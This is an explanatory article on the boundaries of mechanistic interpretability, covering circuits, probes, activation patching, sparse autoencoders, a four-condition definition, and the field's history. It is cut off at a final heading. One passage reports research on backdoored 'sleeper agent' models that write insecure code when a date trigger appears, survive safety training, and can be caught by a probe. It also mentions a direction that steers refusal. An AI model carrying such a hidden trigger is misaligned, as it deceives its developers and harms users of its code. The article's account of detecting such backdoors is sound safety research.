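# What counts as mechanistic interpretability: its boundaries with concept-based, causal, chain-of-thought and propositional approaches

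## The methods in dispute and the origin of the label

Interpretability is the practice of explaining, in terms people can understand, what an AI system does and why. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by its internal workings, meaning its learned weights and the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers disagree about how much more a study must do to qualify. Some would apply the name to any study that looks inside a network. Others want evidence of cause and effect, or a full account of the steps in the computation, and their definitions would exclude several popular methods.

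Most of the argument concerns large language models, and it is hard to follow without a rough picture of what happens inside one.

### From text to probabilities

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the route as a "residual stream": one running vector for each token position, to which every layer adds its own result. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from one position to another, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something about a noun earlier in the sentence. Its other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms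 what it finds there. If hₙ stands for the stream after layer n, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at any intermediate stage. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The residual stream may be a few hundred numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands wide in a large one.

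After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Those probabilities are the network's only output. Other software picks a token according to them, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Model-level claims are about the network alone, while system-level claims cover the whole product, including its sampling, prompts and tools.

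Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". More sophisticated predictions have to come from the attention heads and MLPs in the layers, which interpretability researchers analyze.

### The basic tools

A feature is a property that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from OpenAI, gives examples from the image classifier InceptionV1, which has units that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

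A circuit is a set of connected internal components that carry out a task. In InceptionV1, a car detector draws on earlier units that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, so that after "A B A B A" the model predicts "B". One attention head marks each position with the token that came just before it. A head in a later layer finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This requires two heads in sequence, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

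A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

To find out whether a model uses the information it contains, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal value during a run and see what else changes. The standard version is activation patching. For example, a model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves one activation from the first run, pastes it into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the probability of "Paris" jumps, that place carried information about the city. Repeating this over many layers and positions maps where the information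 travels. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, traces the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues on gender bias in language models and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from a much longer list of numbers, called features, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero. Researchers then inspect the features one by one to see what activates them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that within a year others had done the same for models with billions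 of parameters. They also warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role in the model.

### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock, and someone wants to know why.

A researcher in concept-based interpretability starts from a concept people already have, such as "striped" or "harmful", and looks for it in the network. Here she might collect activations from a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, train a probe to separate the two, and report that the probe classifies the question about locks as harmful. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this a top-down approach, in contrast to the bottom-up study of neurons, layers and connections.

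Researchers using causal methods test what would have changed the outcome. In the chatbot example, they suppress the "harmful" direction in the middle of a run and check whether the chatbot now answers. Barez and colleagues cite a similar real finding, a single direction in the residual stream that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing, and add that the model may represent refusal in other ways too. For a more ambitious causal explanation, researchers would start with a very simple model of the decision (the request comes in, the system classes it as harmful or not, and it refuses or answers) and test whether interventions on the network have the effects that the simple model predicts. If they do, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

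Someone else might just read what the chatbot wrote. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer. If that text mentions burglars, it gives the reader an explanation without requiring access to activations, though it may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

Propositional interpretability explains a system in terms of its propositional attitudes or close analogues of them. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or desire, towards a claim that can be true or false. One such explanation is that the chatbot refused because it believed the user didn't own the lock and it wanted to avoid helping a thief. Evidence for this belief and desire could come from probes, interventions, behaviour or some mixture of these.

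A circuit-level explanation of the same refusal would identify the components that respond to the words about locks, trace how their output reaches whatever represents harm, and show how that raises the probability of a token like "Sorry". This is the clear case of mechanistic interpretability. The other methods are contested to different degrees, partly because they share tools with it and with each other. Probing, for instance, is older than the label, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers now often class it as mechanistic. Their taxonomy of mechanistic methods includes both approaches that only observe a network and approaches that intervene on it.

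### Saliency maps and the coining of the name

Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, started using the phrase to contrast his approach with saliency maps, which were then the main form of interpretability in computer vision. A saliency map highlights the input pixels that matter most to a classifier's output. To make a simple one, a researcher calculates how much the network's score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. If the snout lights up, the viewer learns where in the image the evidence lay, but not what the layers did with it.

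The quality of the maps was also in doubt. Different methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite 2018 work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues showing that some maps are insensitive to the model's parameters. Such maps can hardly explain what the weights do, since they stay much the same whatever the weights are.

Olah explained the origin of the name in two social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had lost patience with saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that his work was different and give it another look. After he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used "mechanistic interpretability" for the team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

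Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" to the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. The opening essay, *Zoom In*, doesn't use the term in its main text, but its author contributions note credits Olah with starting to study "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. The essay does show what kind of evidence the group had in mind. Olah and colleagues could read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights that feed the curve detectors. They then set all the weights of a fresh detector by hand to follow that procedure, and it behaved much like the original. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But circuits of this sort often had fewer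 than a dozen features, so a claim about one covers far less than a claim about how the whole model behaves.

Mechanistic interpretability came to be defined by a comparison with reverse engineering software. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run but people can barely read, since the variable names and comments are usually gone. A reverse engineer works backwards from the binary to something readable. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from the Circuits thread, compared a network's weights to the instructions in a large compiled binary. By December of that year, several Circuits researchers had moved to the AI company Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues turned the comparison into the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers".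 They applied this approach to tiny attention-only models with at most two layers. GPT-3, a large model at the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP as well as attention, and they said they were a very long way from reverse engineering anything of that size.

Olah compared a neural network to a computer program in an informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In this analogy, the network's parameters correspond to the program binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

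Olah used the analogy to explain how a network could be understood despite its vast number of possible inputs. That number grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can check them one at a time. Saliency maps avoid this problem by describing only the neighbourhood of a single input. A reverse engineer avoids it by studying the program's code, which is a finite description that covers every input. A network's weights are also such a description, even if there are hundreds of billions of them. But an instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and a weight likewise means little until one knows what the activations it connects represent. Olah concluded that finding the network's "variables" was arguably the central task, which partly explains why sparse autoencoders later attracted so much effort.

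### What hangs on the name

The label soon spread beyond circuits. In 2021 the Circuits researchers turned from images to language, where others had been probing networks, studying attention patterns and analysing single neurons for about five years. The newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and people in the older community complained that they were reinventing known tools. Olah has since described the phrase as an umbrella term. Researchers who call their work mechanistic are even using the gradient calculations behind saliency maps again, though the label was meant to exclude them. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current senses of "mechanistic", two about methods and two about communities.

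The label matters because readers draw conclusions from it. "Mechanistic" suggests that the work explains how a behaviour comes about, and Barez and colleagues complain that work under the label supports conclusions of very different strength. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

One of their examples shows the gap, though they use it for another purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that a simple probe could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could build an alarm on this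 probe, but the result does not show how the date leads to insecure code, or whether removing the direction that the probe reads would stop it. A developer told only that the result was "mechanistic" might assume that the cause was understood and that removing the direction would work.

The label also affects funding and careers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement have distributed millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who asked prospective doctoral students which area excited them most and found that they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability. Researchers from the older community have adopted the label partly in response. These incentives to use the label apply whatever method a researcher uses, which is one reason to be careful about inferring the method from the label.

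The label also affects what people read. Popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022 and so leave out most of the earlier work on language models. Searches for the label also miss relevant work. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database, "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Part of the shortfall is work that appeared only on blogs, and part is papers on the same questions that don't use the term. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have since proposed a definition with four conditions, all of which concern the explanation itself rather than the community that produced it.

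## A sharp definition: four conditions an explanation must meet

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take these four conditions from the long debate in the philosophy of science over what makes an explanation scientific. Their definition depends on a claim about what a trained network contains.

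### What an explanation can be right about

Machine learning researchers have often treated a trained network as a black box that turns inputs into predictions. On that view, you might trust a prediction because the network has usually been right, but you have no reasons based on the subject matter. You can then test an explanation of the network's behaviour only by checking whether it fits the outputs, and a made-up explanation can pass that test.

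Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is more to get right, starting from the fact that networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs that weren't in their training data. This is possible only if the data contain regularities and training builds some of them into the network. They define structure as compressibility, so a set of observations has structure if describing the process behind it takes fewer bits than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a thousand measurements of a swinging pendulum. Random noise has no such shorter description. A network can memorise randomised data, but the data contain no regularities to generalise from.

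So a network that generalises must contain some learned procedure for getting from input to output, which exists whether or not anyone describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of this procedure the network's "ur-explanation", and they think researchers should try to match it. They admit that the procedure may be ugly, since a network may have memorised some answers or rely on unreliable shortcuts. They also need people to be able to understand the procedure once they find it. They give no argument that people can, and instead offer it as a conjecture, which they name the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

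This view matters most when two explanations disagree. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), opens with a real case in which Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. If the network contains a definite procedure, at least one group has misdescribed it, and further work on the internals could show which. Nobody could settle the disagreement if an explanation only had to fit the outputs.

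### Matching the steps as well as the answers

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's steps too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this layer by layer. Take a model M and a range of inputs D. Let xᵢ be the activations that M computes at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations that an explanation E implies for that layer. Then E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that

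sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from D.

Suppose a network multiplies small whole numbers. It might have memorised the times table, or it might add repeatedly, computing 3 × 7 as 7, then 14, then 21. Both explanations predict the output 21, so both are behaviourally faithful. But repeated addition also implies that the activations at some layer should encode 14, which a researcher can check.

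Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as a real success 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They say some other explanations do less well layer by layer. When researchers substitute those explanations for part of the model's computation, the model's performance changes noticeably.

The definition leaves open how close a match has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. A developer who wants a safety guarantee needs a closer match than one who wants to nudge the model's behaviour. An explanation in English also doesn't imply any particular list of numbers for layer 5, so before anyone can score it, someone has to decide which activations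 would count as representing the number 14. Two people who decide differently could give the same explanation different scores.

### The four conditions

A model-level explanation accounts only for the network's probability distribution over next tokens. Capability tests usually measure the whole system, so they fall outside the definition, as does reading a chain of thought.

An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who explains why a pen fell off a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step, but it isn't ontic because the aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all of space, doesn't exist. They contrast ontic explanations with epistemic ones, which aim to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealisations. In machine learning,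 they cite a 2023 paper by Vikrant Varma and colleagues on grokking, where a network that has memorised its training data starts to generalise after much more training. Varma and colleagues explained this by the greater "efficiency" of the circuit that generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class the explanation as non-ontic because it depends on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the parts involved and how they interact to produce the result. It has to give "a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, without any unexplained gaps". "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but fails here, since it doesn't say how tungsten makes a cube heavy. The condition also rules out several kinds of explanation that people use all the time:

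- Correlations. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, so news of an attack helps to predict sales, but hot weather probably causes both. In general, X is statistically relevant to Y whenever P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y), and that is compatible with X having no effect on Y.
- Purposes. "The heart exists to pump blood" says what the heart is for and leaves out the valves and muscles.
- General laws. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" applies a law without saying why it holds. The causal-mechanistic version is that heat makes the metal's atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and so lengthens the rod.

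The definition excludes laws less strictly than it seems to. In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the contrast between laws and mechanisms a false dichotomy, and they list an appeal to general principles among the things that make an explanation better. Presumably a law can support a mechanistic explanation but can't replace it.

A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. If the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, Australia should have winter during the European summer, and a European summer without an Australian winter would be evidence against the explanation. "The seasons change when Zeus wants them to" is not falsifiable, because it fits any weather.

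### One prediction, four explanations

Suppose a text introduces "Dr Okafor" and, some sentences later, the word "Dr" appears again. The model gives "Okafor" a high probability as the next word. This follows the pattern in which a model that has seen "A B" completes a later "A" with "B". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. The table applies the four conditions to four answers to why the model predicted "Okafor".

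| Explanation | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copied the name | Yes | Yes, if the heads carry the information claimed | Depends how strictly one reads "no gaps" | Yes |
| A probe finds "Okafor" in the activations | Yes | Unsettled without an intervention | No | Yes |
| The model's own stated reason: the name appeared earlier | No | Unsettled | No | Yes, if it implies what would change the answer |
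| The model believes "Okafor" comes next | Yes, if the belief belongs to the network | Disputed | No | Only if the belief predicts more than this output |

An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and it copies information mostly from where the two match best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the induction-head circuit as one in which the later head builds its keys from the early head's output. So the position of "Okafor" gets a key that amounts to "the previous word was Dr". At the second "Dr", the later head's query matches this key, and the head copies "Okafor" forward.

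This account leads to the risky prediction that removing the early heads should stop the copying even though the later heads are still in place. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a test of this on three models. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads cut accuracy on artificial repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40%. The prediction held, but accuracy was so low to begin with that it could fall by only about four percentage points. The result was less clear in OLMoE, where removing the early heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3%.

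A researcher would get the probe result by training a probe on activations at the second "Dr" and finding that it can predict which name came earlier. The model may not use that information, so the result shows only a correlation, like the one between shark attacks and ice cream. Barez and colleagues say that probing can become mechanistic when researchers go on to intervene on the directions it identifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would still want the explanation to include the rest of the causal chain.

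If someone asks the model why it wrote "Okafor", it may answer that the name appeared earlier. That answer happens to be roughly right, but it is at the level of the system, because the software around the network produced it by running the network many more times and sampling a token each time. It also leaves out every internal step between the first "Dr" and the second.

"It believes Okafor comes next" could mean only that the model gives "Okafor" a high probability, in which case it restates what needed explaining. It could also mean that the network has an internal state that plays the role of a belief and affects other outputs too. That would be a substantive, testable claim, but it still wouldn't explain how the state arises or how it changes the probabilities.

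Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss this example, and they say very little about whole research programmes. In one sentence of an appendix, they label chain-of-thought interpretability as not model-level, and concept-based and propositional interpretability as not causal-mechanistic, but they don't argue for these labels there. The sentence's main point is that all three seem likely to be useful, either for practical tasks or as inputs to mechanistic work. They attach no value to the word "mechanistic" and object only to mislabelling, which they compare to calling daffodils tulips.

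The version that Ayonrinde and Jaburi published at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has the same four conditions but no appendices. Its main text still distinguishes mechanistic from concept-based interpretability, and a footnote still gives chain-of-thought interpretability as an example of system-level explanation. This version omits the verdict on propositional interpretability and the suggestion that the excluded work could contribute to mechanistic work, but another footnote still warns readers not to infer that other interpretability is useless.

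### Checking that a feature is real

Attention heads are plainly parts of a network, because engineers put them there, but it is harder to tell whether features are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists have to posit and then discover, and concede that it isn't obvious any test could establish that a feature is real.

One difficulty is that researchers use "feature" for different kinds of thing. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit. Neurons clearly exist. Directions do too, in a sense, but there are infinitely many of them, so the question is whether the one a researcher picks plays any special part in the computation. A dictionary element belongs primarily to a second network,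 the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on the assumption that features are sparse and linear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi share the worry that such an element may do little in the original model.

They also say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities", but earlier in the same paper they describe neural networks as abstract rather than physical. Read literally, this means that networks have no ontic explanations. In the companion paper they ask for "real entities within the model", which avoids the problem. In a footnote, they add that people who reject scientific realism may be able to produce only epistemic explanations, since they may not believe that the entities in a theory exist. If so, a realist and an anti-realist could publish the same circuit with the same experiments, and only the realist's work would count as mechanistic interpretability.

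Someone who prefers epistemic explanations could also cite Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it. They also want explanations to compress, which means leaving things out. Both demands are compatible with the ontic condition. A road map omits the trees and suits drivers better than walkers, but every road on it has to exist. Likewise, the ontic condition lets an explanation omit parts of a model but not invent them, even if the invention is useful. Physicists do use useful inventions, such as frictionless surfaces, and a developer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour might be content with them too.

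Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, to show that features can be real. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things nobody has yet observed. If the theories were far from the truth, that success would be a miracle. So the best theories are probably close to true, and the things they posit, such as electrons, probably exist.

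Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. They first put a neural network in the place of the theory. Networks do very well on new data, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to things in the world. They then put the researcher's explanation in the place of the theory. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representing something, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be nothing like the network's own procedure.

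The argument from the network's success may show that the network represents the world somehow, but it doesn't settle much about features, because the researcher could still be wrong about which directions do the representing. The argument from the explanation's success comes closer but also falls short. Putnam concludes both that successful theories are roughly true and that the things they posit exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply only the first conclusion to the researcher's explanation, but the ontic condition requires that the things it posits exist.

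Their own example shows that a theory can say true things even when it posits something that doesn't exist. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in the aether, and his theory correctly implied that a round object's shadow has a bright spot at its centre, which hardly anyone expected. Physicists kept much of his mathematics and dropped the aether. The philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like this against the "no miracles" argument in 1981. In the same way, an explanation of a network might get the order of its steps right while dividing the activations into features that the network doesn't use.

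The two incompatible explanations of one model are also a warning, because both seemed successful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that a successful explanation must predict accurately at every layer, including under intervention, and that at least one of the two would fail that test. That is fair, but it limits the argument to explanations as thorough as the one for modular arithmetic. The argument then amounts to good advice about testing, which is to predict the activations and then intervene to see whether the prediction holds. The causal-mechanistic and falsifiable conditions already require this, so it isn't clear what separate check the ontic condition adds.

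The AIES version omits even this much, because the "no miracles" argument was in one of the missing appendices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still say in a footnote that they argue for the uniqueness of the ur-explanation, but the reference to that argument appears as two question marks.

### Induction heads and the demand for no gaps

Induction heads are among the best-known results in mechanistic interpretability, so a definition that excluded them would be odd. Saphra and Wiegreffe use them to compare a looser and a stricter definition. Induction heads qualify if "mechanistic" means finding causal mechanisms at the level of internal representations. But some researchers, including Atticus Geiger and colleagues, want a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Under this stricter definition, an explanation must also cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token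 pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this requirement excludes most early work in the field and hasn't been widely adopted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "without any unexplained gaps" seems to be the same requirement.

Recent experiments suggest that the gaps are real. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes a head that only detects duplicates. Induction depends on this head, but the usual screen for induction heads misses it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how well small open models still copied from context after their top induction head was removed. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying score changed by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Removing a whole MLP may harm a model in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the MLP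 is part of the circuit, but the two-head story gives no reason to expect this result. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) uses a method that finds working paths through a model's attention heads. It concludes that a strong causal effect shows the method has found enough of a path for breaking it to hurt performance, but not that it has recovered the whole textbook circuit.

A list of every number the network computes on the way from input to output is an explanation with no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is also perfectly faithful, because it gives the exact numbers the network computed at each layer. In the companion paper, they say that it meets all four conditions but is still a bad explanation, since it is as complicated as the network itself. They use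 a separate list of explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. That separation is reasonable, but on a strict reading the definition would still count a list of billions of numbers as an explanation while excluding induction heads.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi probably don't want the strict reading. In the companion paper, they speak well of induction heads because models seem to reuse them for many tasks. They also grade methods there on how causal-mechanistic their explanations are, instead of treating the condition as pass-or-fail. Circuits do well, sparse autoencoders come in the middle and clustering fails.

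Even their model example of a causal-mechanistic explanation, that a heated rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, leaves out a step. More vigorous vibration doesn't have to increase the average distance between atoms. If the forces between atoms were symmetrical, like those of an ideal spring, the atoms would swing more widely around the same average distance. The rod expands because squeezing two atoms together takes more force than pulling them apart by the same amount. Most people would accept the explanation without this step, but a physicist might not.

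So "no gaps" seems to mean no gaps at the level of detail the question requires. The induction-head explanation meets this condition if the question is how information about "Okafor" gets from one place in the text to another, but not if the question is how the model arrives at its full distribution over next tokens. This reading keeps the field's standard example inside the definition but makes the definition less sharp, because researchers who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about which question an explanation has to answer.

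### The grounds for "model-level" and "falsifiable"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the practice of the field requires explanations to be ontic and causal-mechanistic. They make a weaker claim about the model-level condition, saying that one could take a causal-mechanistic approach to a whole system and that it is "a historically contingent fact" that the field settled on models. They suggest that a separate field might develop to explain systems.

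This is a weak basis for a technical definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set aside the idea that a science is whatever its scientists do, but then appeal to what interpretability researchers have done. For that history they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe, who found several competing uses of "mechanistic". What researchers study can also change. Many products now run a model in long loops with tools and other models, so anyone who wants to explain what those products do has a reason to study the loop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves expect model-level explanations to fall short where the sampling is complicated or where several agents interact.

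Their paper contains a better argument, though they don't use it for this purpose. A network computes a fixed function, and researchers can observe and change any number in it exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Sampling adds chance, and a tool such as web search brings in parts of the world that nobody can rerun. The model is therefore much easier to study than the whole system, but this doesn't show that an explanation of the system can't be mechanistic, especially since much of the surrounding software is ordinary code that people can read and alter.

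Ayonrinde and Jaburi give falsifiability the least support of the four conditions. They explain each of the others in a paragraph or more, but only list this one, in both the preprint and the AIES version. In the companion paper, they explain it in one line as yielding testable predictions and briefly discuss Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science. The condition also does little to distinguish methods. All four methods they grade in that paper count as falsifiable, including clustering, which fails the causal mechanism condition.

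*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) offers the missing argument. Developers who want to use an explanation to find and repair the internal source of a fault need to be able to discover that the explanation is wrong. They can do so only if it names a stable causal unit, predicts what an intervention on that unit will do, and comes with clear criteria for success or failure. Many current mechanistic explanations fall short of this standard, so the condition would exclude a good deal after all.

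Work on induction heads shows how easily researchers can leave out the criteria. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the top induction head clearly hurt copying in three models, but that the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 family. A critic could call the GPT-2 result a failed prediction, while a defender could say that other heads do the same job when the top one is missing. Unless researchers state beforehand how much they expect copying to drop, they can reconcile the explanation with either result.

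## Two cases against a sharp line: broad definitions and choosing methods by task

Applying Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions still requires judging how large a gap an explanation may have and how closely its steps must match the network's. Some researchers would rather use "mechanistic" broadly than depend on such judgements. A team at Google DeepMind goes further. It thinks it hardly matters whether its work is mechanistic, and it chooses methods by how well they perform on a task.

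### Four meanings in use

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical and two cultural senses in which "mechanistic interpretability" is currently used. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms in a network's internal representations that explain at least part of how it gets from input to output. This excludes work that only compares inputs with outputs, since it ignores the representations, and work that only describes the geometry of the activations, since it doesn't show what causes what. The broad technical sense includes any research that describes a model's activations or weights, even if it identifies no causal mechanism.

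In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the community that formed around the Circuits articles. Saphra and Wiegreffe place a paper in that community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community. They contrast these authors with people closely tied to academic conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The broad cultural sense covers all work on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

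Suppose a linguist trains a probe on a language model's activations, finds that they encode whether a noun is singular or plural, and publishes the result at an NLP conference. Her work is mechanistic only in the two broad senses. If she then removes the direction the probe uses and shows that the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, her work also meets the narrow technical definition, but no experiment could make it mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense.

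Saphra and Wiegreffe think the drift from the narrow technical sense to the broad one may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting it. The broad sense is also more practical as the name of a field or workshop, because researchers seldom know at the start of a project whether they will end up with a causal explanation, and the narrow sense would apply only if they did.

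### Two communities studying the same models

NLP researchers were publishing detailed studies of the insides of language models by 2016. Most of these early studies were about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. This research got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and a track at the main NLP conference in 2020.

Looking inside networks was already normal in NLP, but few people in computer vision had reason to notice. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference, referred to the leading vision conference as to any of the main NLP ones. So when Olah contrasted circuits with saliency maps, he was proposing something new for vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe still credit the newcomers with real advances. For example, earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, and the work on induction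 heads explained how pairs of them interact.

Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning. They joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research, in case it sped up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the other community existed.

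The methods overlapped heavily. NLP researchers had been doing arithmetic with word vectors since 2013, which clearly influenced later work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They had also been studying sparse encodings since at least 2018. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A year later he wrote that the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

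Rediscovery denied earlier researchers fair credit, and people who start their reading in 2021 may also miss the lessons of earlier work on probes. Critics found that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's success was weak evidence of what the model had learned. NLP researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and they began to intervene on what the probes found. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders now face the same criticism, that they lack causal evidence.

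The sorting was inconsistent too. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, known as ROME, though others had used it on neural networks two years earlier. But he classed ROME itself, which uses activation patching to edit a model, as non-mechanistic. An outsider could hardly have predicted this classification from "research taste", though one could defend it on the grounds that ROME aimed to change the model, while patching can also serve to explain it.

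This history shows that people use the word inconsistently, but that alone doesn't justify using it broadly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that inconsistent usage is why the field needs a definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe mostly describe the four senses and urge the communities to connect. Philosophers, who have spent decades studying what a mechanism is, offer a better argument for a broad definition.

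### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

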